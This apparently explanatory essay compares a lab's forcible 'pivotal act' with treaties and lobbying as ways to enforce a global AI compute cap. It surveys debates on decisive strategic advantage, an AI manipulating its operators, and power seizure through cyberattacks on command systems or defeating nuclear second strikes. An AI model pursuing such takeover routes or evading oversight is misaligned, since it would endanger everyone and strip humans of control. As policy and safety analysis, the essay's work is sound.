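# Pivotal acts and decisive strategic advantage as routes to AI policy goals, compared with conventional policy influence

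## Restricting compute: the goal and the means of enforcing it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of their leaders, and many outside researchers, think that a future system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A lab that shares this fear and concludes that some AI development must stop everywhere would need a way to bring that about.

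A lab can stop its own work, but that achieves little. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that a lab that slows down while ahead gains only as much time as its lead allows, and that a lab that drops out leaves the danger from those that continue. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. The rule therefore has to bind everyone, and someone has to enforce it. Governments do this within their own countries, but Carlsmith notes that no body has that role among states, and he is unsure that creating one would be a good idea.

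That leaves a lab with three routes. It could use a powerful AI system to forcibly prevent everyone else from building dangerous ones. This is called a pivotal act, and it may require a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination. The lab could instead influence existing governments to adopt and enforce the rule. Or it could look to states to act jointly, through a treaty with shared inspections.

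Restricting compute by force depends on hard power, the ability to make others comply through force, sabotage or the threat of either. Influencing governments is part of conventional policy influence, which means changing rules through persuasion, lobbying, elections, legislation, standards and diplomacy. States acting jointly may use both, since they can negotiate a treaty and back it with a threat of force.

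### Why compute is the usual target

A rule on AI development could restrict data, algorithms, skilled people or compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run AI systems and the chips that supply it. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy and send across a border for almost nothing. Skilled people have civil liberties, and nobody has a good way to measure talent. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are much easier to govern because they are physical objects. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A government can forbid the sale of chips to a particular user, and an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works.

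AI chips also depend on very few firms. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this concentration to last for some years, so they think it is feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

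In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to manage because manufacturers can build locks into them, such as a licence that expires after a set amount of training. The comparison is imperfect because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by roughly two-thirds every year, which is not true of the uranium needed for a bomb.

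The case for limiting compute also assumes that compute drives capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, on its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 to about 69 per cent. Compute accounted for only 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, but for 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the best ones. On a second benchmark, of difficult mathematics, the share at the frontier was about three-quarters. The compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. A cap would therefore affect frontier models most, as its advocates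 intend.

### What a FLOP threshold measures

Policymakers usually state a limit on training in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out in the whole training run. For a language model, Mertens and colleagues use a standard estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer knows N and D in advance, so a regulator can ask for C before training begins.

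FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) compare FLOP to the distance a car travels, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. A cluster of chips that performs 10²⁰ operations per second reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days.

Governments have mostly used such thresholds to decide which models to scrutinise. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 key definitions*, a guide for businesses; developers may build models above it, but they have to report incidents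 and test the models against attack. Pistillo and colleagues favour this limited use of thresholds, as "a filter and a trigger" for further scrutiny. They argue that compute does not track every risk and is an imprecise sign of how harmful a model may be.

### A global compute cap

A compute cap is a stricter instrument that forbids training runs above a stated amount of compute. A worldwide cap would apply to each training run, by any lab in any country. It would restrict only runs above the limit, so people could keep using existing AI systems. Because this is narrow for a worldwide rule, it is a fair test of how much power enforcement takes.

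Proposed ceilings on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10²⁵ as a possible initial ceiling. Aguirre would start at 10²⁷ and separately limit how fast systems may run. The lowest ceiling would ban runs of a size that developers had already completed by 2025, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows at what scale the danger starts.

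All of them put the main restriction on training, because enforcement is much harder once a training run has finished. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run afterwards. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone.

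### What the threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, and a fixed threshold does not adjust for this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of this algorithmic progress, which are how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability and how much capability rises on a fixed compute budget. The first matters most for a cap because it determines how soon developers can reach a forbidden capability without exceeding the cap.

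Estimates of the pace vary a great deal. Scher and colleagues work with a threefold reduction per year, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

where C₀ is the compute needed today. With r = 3, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²² in a little over four years. It has then dropped from the level that Scher and colleagues would ban to the level below which they would not even ask for approval. With r = 60 this takes about fourteen months.

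Mertens and colleagues also found that the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro (15 per cent, after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers within the period they studied, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. This fits their finding that compute matters most at the frontier, where a developer needs enormous compute to do something new but much less to repeat it a year or two later. The 8,000-fold figure comes from the most efficient small models and a low score, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall. Even the 50-fold figure is already a problem for a compute threshold that is meant to stay fixed.

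Progress may also come in jumps. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), efficiency gains depend on the scale of training. At 2023 levels of compute, a single design change, from LSTM networks (an older type of language model) to the transformer, which current models use, accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Even if a regulator lowered the cap a little each year, another such discovery could suddenly leave it too high.

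Limits on training compute have other gaps. "Reasoning" models do better when they compute for longer on each question, which happens after training. Some specialised models need little compute and could still be dangerous, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. If methods for spreading one training run over many small clusters improve, a run could break the rules even though each cluster complies with them.

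The obvious remedy is to revise the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that lowers it when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. However, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and member governments had urged it to. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy or use of tools when it decides whether the model poses a systemic risk. A flat worldwide ban would lack this flexibility, and every revision would cause a new dispute among states.

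### What an enforcer has to do

Whoever enforces the cap has four tasks: to detect violations, to stop them, to withstand retaliation, and to keep this up for years.

Aguirre expects that, once a legal limit exists, checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. That is plausible for new chips and for a cap as high as his, but chips that manufacturers have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The ownership of the other 4.5 million is less certain. They conclude that, as the threshold falls, the search for hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Scher and colleagues also expect that, even if the United States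 had declared every chip it owned, China would assume it was hiding some, and vice versa.

Detecting a violation does not stop it. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat making rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance as separate jobs. For a state that openly trains models above the compute cap, Scher and colleagues list diplomacy and economic sanctions as responses, along with other means of disrupting the work, which they describe in general terms. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not specify a response. Overall, these proposals give far more detail about catching violators than about how to respond to them.

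A government may retaliate against enforcement. It can answer sanctions with sanctions and force with force, and if the enforcer is a company, it can arrest the company's staff and seize the data centres within its reach. Barnett thinks that economic pressure or the threat of force might deal with a small number of states that refuse to comply, but that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, which would make deterrence too weak. A threat also has little deterrent effect if the party making it could not survive retaliation.

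The enforcer's last task is to keep the restrictions in place for as long as they are needed. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to hold until researchers have a record of success in alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend), which they say could take decades. During that time the compute needed for a dangerous system would keep falling, so the enforcer would have to monitor ever smaller sites. Eventually home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think that nobody should. They would therefore restrict AI research as well, and keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can do it. Barnett agrees that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. The enforcer of a rule about large data centres would then also be supervising scientists around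 the world. A participant in the online discussion *Draconian measures can increase the risk* objected that whoever ran such a regime would necessarily hold great power.

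## What a pivotal act is, and the argument that one is needed

The idea that a single lab should carry out a pivotal act comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He worries that even after a careful lab has built a powerful AI system and kept it under control, its competitors can still build one that they do not control.

### Definition and history

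Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 for Arbital, a reference website. *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Very little that people do this decade will matter in a billion years, but whether humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI will. Curing cancer would not be a pivotal act, because it would not reduce the danger from AI.

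Yudkowsky wanted a term for actions that make the difference by themselves. He called "pivotal act" a "guarded term", meaning one that people will want to stretch and should not. In his example, a funder offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant would rather write a paper he knows he can finish, such as one on self-driving lorries and unemployment. The applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile to each other, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step may be true, but lorry drivers' jobs are one of a great many influences on growth, so the paper changes almost nothing.

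Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The deck has a few aces, which stand for superintelligent systems, with red aces for good ones and black aces for disasters. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome, but he would not call it pivotal, because the game would be much the same.

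At first "pivotal" covered disasters too, so an AI that wiped out humanity was also a pivotal event. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, found this confusing. He thought destroying the world was far easier than saving it, so he couldn't say how hard pivotal acts were without knowing which kind someone meant. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, he edited the page to limit the term to beneficial acts and call the disasters "existential catastrophes".

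Many people picked up the term from context without reading the definition. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as Raemon complained that they were using it for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) by a few years or decades. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, a question-and-answer page, describes this as the common usage now and notes that Yudkowsky meant an act that uses powerful AI. His own list is a little wider, since it includes making people much more intelligent and does not require an AI to do it.

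### Which actions count

In the strict sense, a pivotal act must transform humanity's long-term prospects, while in the loose sense it only has to delay dangerous AI. Several of the usual examples qualify in one sense but not the other.

| Action | Strict usage | Loose usage |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying all AI chips and preventing anyone from replacing them | Yes | Yes |
| Destroying the world's chip factories once | No | Yes |
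| Copying researchers into computers and running them at high speed | Yes | No |
| Building an AI that only proves theorems | No | No |
| A temporary moratorium by treaty | Only with a plan for using the time | Yes |
| A world government that monitors dangerous technology | Borderline | Yes |

The best-known example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI designs microscopic machines that find and destroy the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Yudkowsky does not propose doing this, and in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power that a lab would need. The machines would have to work outdoors among people, animals and infrastructure without harming them, and he thinks an AI that could manage this would be needlessly hard to align. He has an easier act in mind but has not said publicly what it is, because he thinks every act that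 is strong enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can respectably discuss. This weakens his case, because outsiders can examine only the GPU example and must trust that an easier act exists.

Yudkowsky does not count destroying the chip factories as a pivotal act, even though it would be a huge event, because within a generation people would have rebuilt them or better algorithms would have made the old chips sufficient. The person who raised this example objected that if the danger is six months to two years away, a ten-year delay gives researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Bensinger partly agrees. He thinks a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if some other project would make humanity safe within six years.

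A fixed compute cap also only postpones a dangerous capability. Under the strict usage, a cap would count as a pivotal act only if the enforcer kept tightening it for as long as necessary, or if researchers solved alignment in the meantime.

A pivotal act need not stop competitors. In an example on Arbital, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that one day gives them about 27 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, and competitors are free to carry on, but the researchers are no longer in a hurry. An AI that can only prove theorems does not help in this way, because nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Yudkowsky says that MIRI would make a theorem-proving AI a high priority if anyone found such a theorem.

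### The argument that the first lab must act

The case for a pivotal act has four premises:

- A sufficiently powerful AI system that is not aligned would destroy the world.
- Soon after one lab is able to build such a system, others will be able to as well.
- Persuasion and agreements will not stop all of them in time.
- People cannot stop them by force or ingenuity without help from a powerful AI.

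If all four are true, the world survives only if the first lab with a powerful and controllable AI uses it to stop the others.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the argument online with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more hopeful about alignment. Yudkowsky told him that, even if things went well, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many would have it for all of them to hold back. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to. He reasons that, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, a developer needs a smaller and smaller share of the world's compute. If the compute needed falls at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a lab with a ninth of the leader's compute could do what the leader did two years earlier.

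The number of actors matters because one failure is enough. If each of n actors has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 per cent (an invented figure), P is about 11 per cent a year with six actors and about 87 per cent with a hundred. Making most of the actors more careful helps less than it seems to, because the careless ones account for most of the risk.

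This is also why Yudkowsky has little hope for agreements. He writes that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only gain time unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he pointed out that leaders at Facebook's AI lab openly dismissed talk of AGI safety. When a reader of *AGI Ruin* suggested talking to the heads of the leading labs before considering anything so drastic, others replied that new companies could always start up, that China's government would also have to agree, and that everyone would have a strong reason to cheat. Any worldwide compute cap faces these difficulties. They show that an agreement would be hard to reach and keep, but the premise is the stronger claim that it will fail.

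### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI too weak to hurt anyone could not perform a pivotal act: "There are no pivotal weak acts." The people a lab wants to stop do not want to stop, and they are about as capable as the lab. If a weak AI could find a way to stop them, people could probably have found it too, and nobody has. The lab therefore needs an AI that can do things people cannot, so it cannot rely on the AI's weakness for safety. He compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design keeps working.

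The lab also cannot use trial and error to learn how to destroy the world's GPUs, because everyone would notice the first attempt. It has to train its AI on safe tasks and rely on the AI to stay aligned when it does a dangerous one for the first time.

One weakness in this reasoning is that an AI can add labour as well as ideas. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects early systems to carry out large technical projects by combining many smaller tasks, each practised with quick feedback. He thinks their speed and low cost could let them transform the world well before they understand most of it better than people do. If so, many fairly safe systems might together achieve something that no group of people could.

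Another commenter proposed an AI with the ability of ten leading mathematicians, which would do the equivalent of twenty years' work on an alignment textbook for human experts to check. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check such work. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, because in almost every field of research it is much easier to verify a result than to produce it. His point is persuasive for mathematical proofs, which a computer can check line by line, but less so for a plan whose effects nobody sees until someone carries it out.

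### Why a limited task might need less alignment

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is extremely hard, but his plan requires very little of it. The AI would perform one task and then stop, so it would only have to do the task without killing everyone. It would not have to understand and care about what people value, as an AI that ran the world on humanity's behalf would. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a system that completed a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. On Arbital he says the central question for anyone designing a limited AI is which pivotal act would let them build a much safer system, because the system can do that act and not certain other things.

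Ngo suggested the task could be alignment research. Yudkowsky answered that this was among the more dangerous choices, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. An AI that is good at both is well placed to improve itself and manipulate its operators. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that thinks about engineering and as little else as possible. He expects the first workable solution to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI away from dangerous subjects it does not need.

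Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such a separation is possible. Ngo thought that an AI trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that the skills overlap more than they appear to, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He conceded that an AI might prove one very hard theorem by combining a great many shallow patterns, without any deep understanding, but he argued that solving alignment is not that kind of problem.

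This leaves few tasks that would suit the plan, because the task must be powerful enough to stop every other developer without requiring the abilities that would make the AI uncontrollable. Yudkowsky admits that his own example does not meet both requirements, and he has not published one that does.

### Whether the argument assumes a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky expects AI to improve very abruptly at some point. A system that could speed up its own development might go from modest to overwhelming ability before anyone else could respond. Christiano thinks this is unlikely. In his view, AI systems will get better at AI research gradually, and will do it in much the same way as human researchers. By the time one of them could overpower humanity with advanced nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems would already have transformed science, or killed people in some more ordinary way. He still thinks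 AI could go from having a large effect on the world to making it unrecognisable within a few years, or possibly months.

In Christiano's view, many aligned systems reduce the danger together. They speed up alignment research, produce convincing evidence of the risk, and use up "free energy", his term for unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI could use to grow explosively. No single act has to be pivotal, and he thinks the search for one misleads labs about what they should be doing. A gradual takeoff would also make a pivotal act harder to carry out, since a lab's rivals would have AI systems almost as good as its own.

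Bensinger does not think the argument depends on a sudden takeoff. Even if aligned systems were just as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, he would still expect everyone to die without an immediate pivotal act, because attackers have the advantage of needing to succeed only once. Christiano answered that the same could be said of terrorists. He expects the balance between attack and defence to shift gradually, giving societies time to build protective technology, then to pass laws and sign treaties against particular dangers, and eventually perhaps to form a strong world government.

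He also objects to measuring that time in calendar years. If AI speeds up research, it can speed up negotiation and law-making too, so two years might contain as much thought and action as several decades do now. This is plausible for drafting a treaty or checking compliance, but for ratification, parliaments and voters would have to move faster as well, unless they let AI systems decide for them.

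Another critic, replying to Raemon, compared AI to a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection. Very little of its safety comes from one heroic intervention. He also expected developers to want better alignment for commercial reasons, since aligned systems work better. Bensinger thought this too general to be useful. Most complex systems do become safe gradually, but that rule can't be used to tell whether AGI is an exception. He sees no steady process leading from the present to a good outcome, and he expects humanity to die out unless someone uses new technology to stop AGI from spreading. Bensinger is right that a general rule cannot settle the matter, but his reply does not show that AGI is an exception. To show that, he needs the premises about speed and the advantage of attackers.

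### Whether ordinary politics is likelier to work

Christiano thinks people at MIRI expect a strong world government to come from a lab taking over the world rather than from gradual political change or conflict among states. He disagrees, and complained that they had neither argued for this view nor acknowledged how surprising it was. Another participant replied that he found Christiano's view just as surprising and that Christiano had not argued for it either. Neither offered figures or historical cases.

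Christiano describes a decision not to build powerful AI as a difficult policy problem, because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. He accepts that restricting powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival. Choosing the lab's route over the political one would therefore take extreme confidence about how governments will behave, and he does not think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident.

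This is a serious problem for the premise about persuasion. Yudkowsky gives many reasons to expect politics to fail, but he also believes a lab will almost certainly fail to align its AI. If both routes are unlikely to work, the argument depends on how they compare, so evidence that one is difficult is not enough.

### Whether aligned AI could defend the world without a ban

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, questions whether anyone would have to stop the later developers. Suppose the first AI systems are aligned well enough to do AI research and run industry and security forces. They could then improve their technology as far as it will go and build an enormous industrial base, partly from unclaimed resources in space. An unaligned system that appeared later might match their technology, but it would still have far fewer resources.

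Shulman also expects defence to become much stronger. Physical barriers, detection and sterilisation could block biological weapons. A very wealthy defender could find and repair the software flaws that a poor attacker might discover. If no defence could stop some weapon, the larger civilisation would learn of it first and could ban that weapon specifically. In the formula above, the number of actors n would keep growing while p fell towards zero.

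He concludes that the need for a ban after the invention of AGI comes almost entirely from failures of alignment. A lab that cannot align its AI at all cannot safely perform a pivotal act, and a lab that can align its AI well enough to let it grow and run an economy may not need to. The argument for a pivotal act applies to the cases in between, where a lab can trust its AI with one enormous task but little else. Yudkowsky expects to be in this position at best, which is why he puts so much weight on limited tasks. The argument is much weaker for someone who expects alignment to be easier than that, or unachievable.

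Shulman's own proposal also depends on politics. A critic answered that an AI aligned with people would have to respect their wishes, and that most people would fear an industrial base more powerful than they are and want to restrain it. Shulman accepted that the choices would look alarming. Growth on this scale could let one country disarm its rivals, so governments would have to reach verifiable agreements or expand as fast as they could.

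*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that the first AGIs will obey their owners, and argues that such systems will spread unless someone performs a pivotal act. Each owner would then have a reason to attack first, because an attacker could hide, improve their AI rapidly and probably win. A vicious owner might attack first while better people hoped for peace. Technical alignment does not remove this danger, because it comes from human intentions. Shulman's defences might remove it, provided that the well-meaning side gets far enough ahead before the systems spread. The dispute is then about how long that lead takes to build, which both sides have estimated only informally.

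Even if a lab could align the AI, Yudkowsky does not see how the lab would get to the point of using it. He does not expect the present owners of the big labs, or the governments of the countries where the labs operate, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that merely planning one would push a lab towards rash behaviour. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he favours reaching the same result through many institutions.

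## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and who could gain one

To stop every other developer, a lab would need not only a better AI system but also enough power that nobody could prevent it from acting or make it back down afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme form of this position a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. The other advantages can include money, allies, weapons and territory, so a state that already has these might need a smaller technical lead than a company would.

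### How it differs from other kinds of lead

A company can lead its market without having power over anyone who does not want its product. Selling a technology also tends to spread it. Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, points out that small groups usually sell or lease what they invent, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Grace adds that the inventor of writing would probably have been wrong to keep it secret, though they might have thought it ideal for seizing power for themselves.

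A lead in AI capability also differs from a decisive strategic advantage. Even if all the copies of one AI system could together do more than the rest of humanity, its developer could still be far from dominating the world, because thousands of customers would be using those copies for their own purposes. Grace notes that this usually happens with new technology.

Even great military superiority may not give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are much stronger. The United States still cannot dictate to Russia on the matters Russia cares about most, because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation.

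Bostrom also uses the term "singleton" for a single decision-making agency at the highest level in the world, powerful enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to create a singleton by domination. Whoever has that ability may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail. States could also create a singleton by consent, and it might not interfere with most of life.

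Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, uses a narrower definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. An actor has the advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it kept developing its own, and if it might plausibly choose to. Under this definition, a weapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not give a democracy a decisive advantage, because no democracy would use it. The definition closely describes an enforcer that imposes a compute cap on others and exempts itself. The drawback of including willingness is that other states cannot observe what a lab is willing to do, so they will probably plan around what it is able to do.

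### How it relates to a pivotal act

A decisive strategic advantage is a position that its holder could use to carry out a pivotal act. The holder could do something much smaller with it than rule the world, such as help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

Some proposed pivotal acts would not require a decisive strategic advantage. Running copies of alignment researchers at high speed, for instance, requires no power over anyone else, whereas destroying all AI chips and preventing their replacement would require a great deal of it.

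Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which can frighten others into giving way without being used, from covert ones, which work only while others do not know about them. A lab with a covert capability might win one confrontation but be unable to win the next, once others know about it. One win could be enough for an act with permanent effects. But a compute cap has to be enforced for years, and everyone would know by then what the lab could do.

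### Research, industry and cyber operations

Bostrom expects a large enough gap in capability to produce a decisive advantage, but the AI system's owner would still have to turn that lead into something other people cannot resist. Pimpale thinks the means of doing so will probably be technologies that people already foresee, because an AI would reach those before anything stranger. H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in this way, describing them in a 1914 novel about thirty years before anyone built one.

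Faster research is the most direct route to a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that did the work of many scientists could give its owner weapons or defences that rivals would not have for decades. Christiano calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that the team would only have to overpower the part of the economy that matters, such as the world's armed forces. Christiano replied that the team would still be smaller than those forces after a 1,000-fold increase.

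Research mainly requires compute and electricity, but new weapons also require laboratories, materials and tests. Pimpale expects that if AI keeps developing as it is now, a system will take months to years to go from human level to strongly superhuman. Building a weapon and fitting it into existing forces would take more time, and the weapon might not work in the field.

Industrial growth needs the most from the physical world: land, energy, factories and suppliers. A billion-dollar project is roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would have to double almost seventeen times to match it. That would take about seventeen years at one doubling a year, and still five and a half years at one every four months. Past technologies spread slowly. Electricity took more than fifty years to transform manufacturing, according to a historical study by Jeffrey Ding quoted in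 Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*. AI might shorten this by designing factories and training workers, but someone would still have to build the factories.

Cyber operations need the fewest resources, since the attacker may only require computers and a way into the target's systems. They could also be the quickest. Pimpale asks whether an employee who controlled a superintelligent system for only a few hours could gain a decisive advantage, and a cyberattack is one of the few methods that could plausibly work in that time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI could threaten the systems through which leaders command their forces, and that states have not yet developed an equivalent of their procedures for nuclear crises. But a cyberattack does not occupy territory or destroy most weapons. The victim can disconnect and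 repair its systems, and can retaliate with whatever still works. To achieve complete domination, the attacker would also have to disable the victim's forces, including its nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten terrible damage to an opponent that is stronger in every other way. The threat depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all other states' arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage.

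In their joint interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to remove a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons, cut the communications its leaders use to order retaliation, or build defences that stop the retaliating missiles.

Submarines are the main reason they doubt that an attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, background noise hides the faint sounds submarines make, and modern designs are so quiet that submarines have collided with each other. AI could combine data from many sensors to find signals that people miss, but the other side could jam the sensors or send out decoys. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every one at the same moment.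 Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least twenty years.

There have been exceptions. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean. But it still could not find all Soviet weapons at once.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the calculation that a would-be attacker faces. Let π be the chance of destroying the rival's entire arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of attacking. The attacker breaks even if winning is worth

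V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1, in arbitrary units. If π is 50 per cent, victory has to be worth 102, more than the damage from retaliation. At 90 per cent it has to be worth about 12, and at 99 per cent only 2. A strike could therefore become tempting before it was certain to work. Getting near those percentages is hard, though, because the attacker has to succeed against every part of the arsenal. With four independent parts and a 95 per cent chance against each, the chance of succeeding against all four is 81 per cent. A leader would also have to believe the estimate. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons are.

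For AGI, the same paper replaces this calculation with an assumption that the first country with an aligned AGI will dominate its rival in every domain, so that no second strike is possible. The model is a poor guide to whether AI would undo deterrence because it assumes the answer.

Pimpale (2026) argues for that conclusion in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks second strikes have been safe so far more because stopping them is expensive than because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to 100,000 dollars for one side only, that side can afford to outbuild its rival. He argues that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A leading country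 could then afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to find most of a rival's weapons and stop the rest.

Pimpale's main evidence on costs is the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. AI might do much of this work. Even if both costs fell to zero, the total would fall only two- or threefold, because production accounts for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects savings there too, since engineers do part of that work and the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing. He also thinks military products have more paperwork and expensive labour to cut. His tenfold reduction is possible on these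 assumptions, but the accounts alone support a smaller one.

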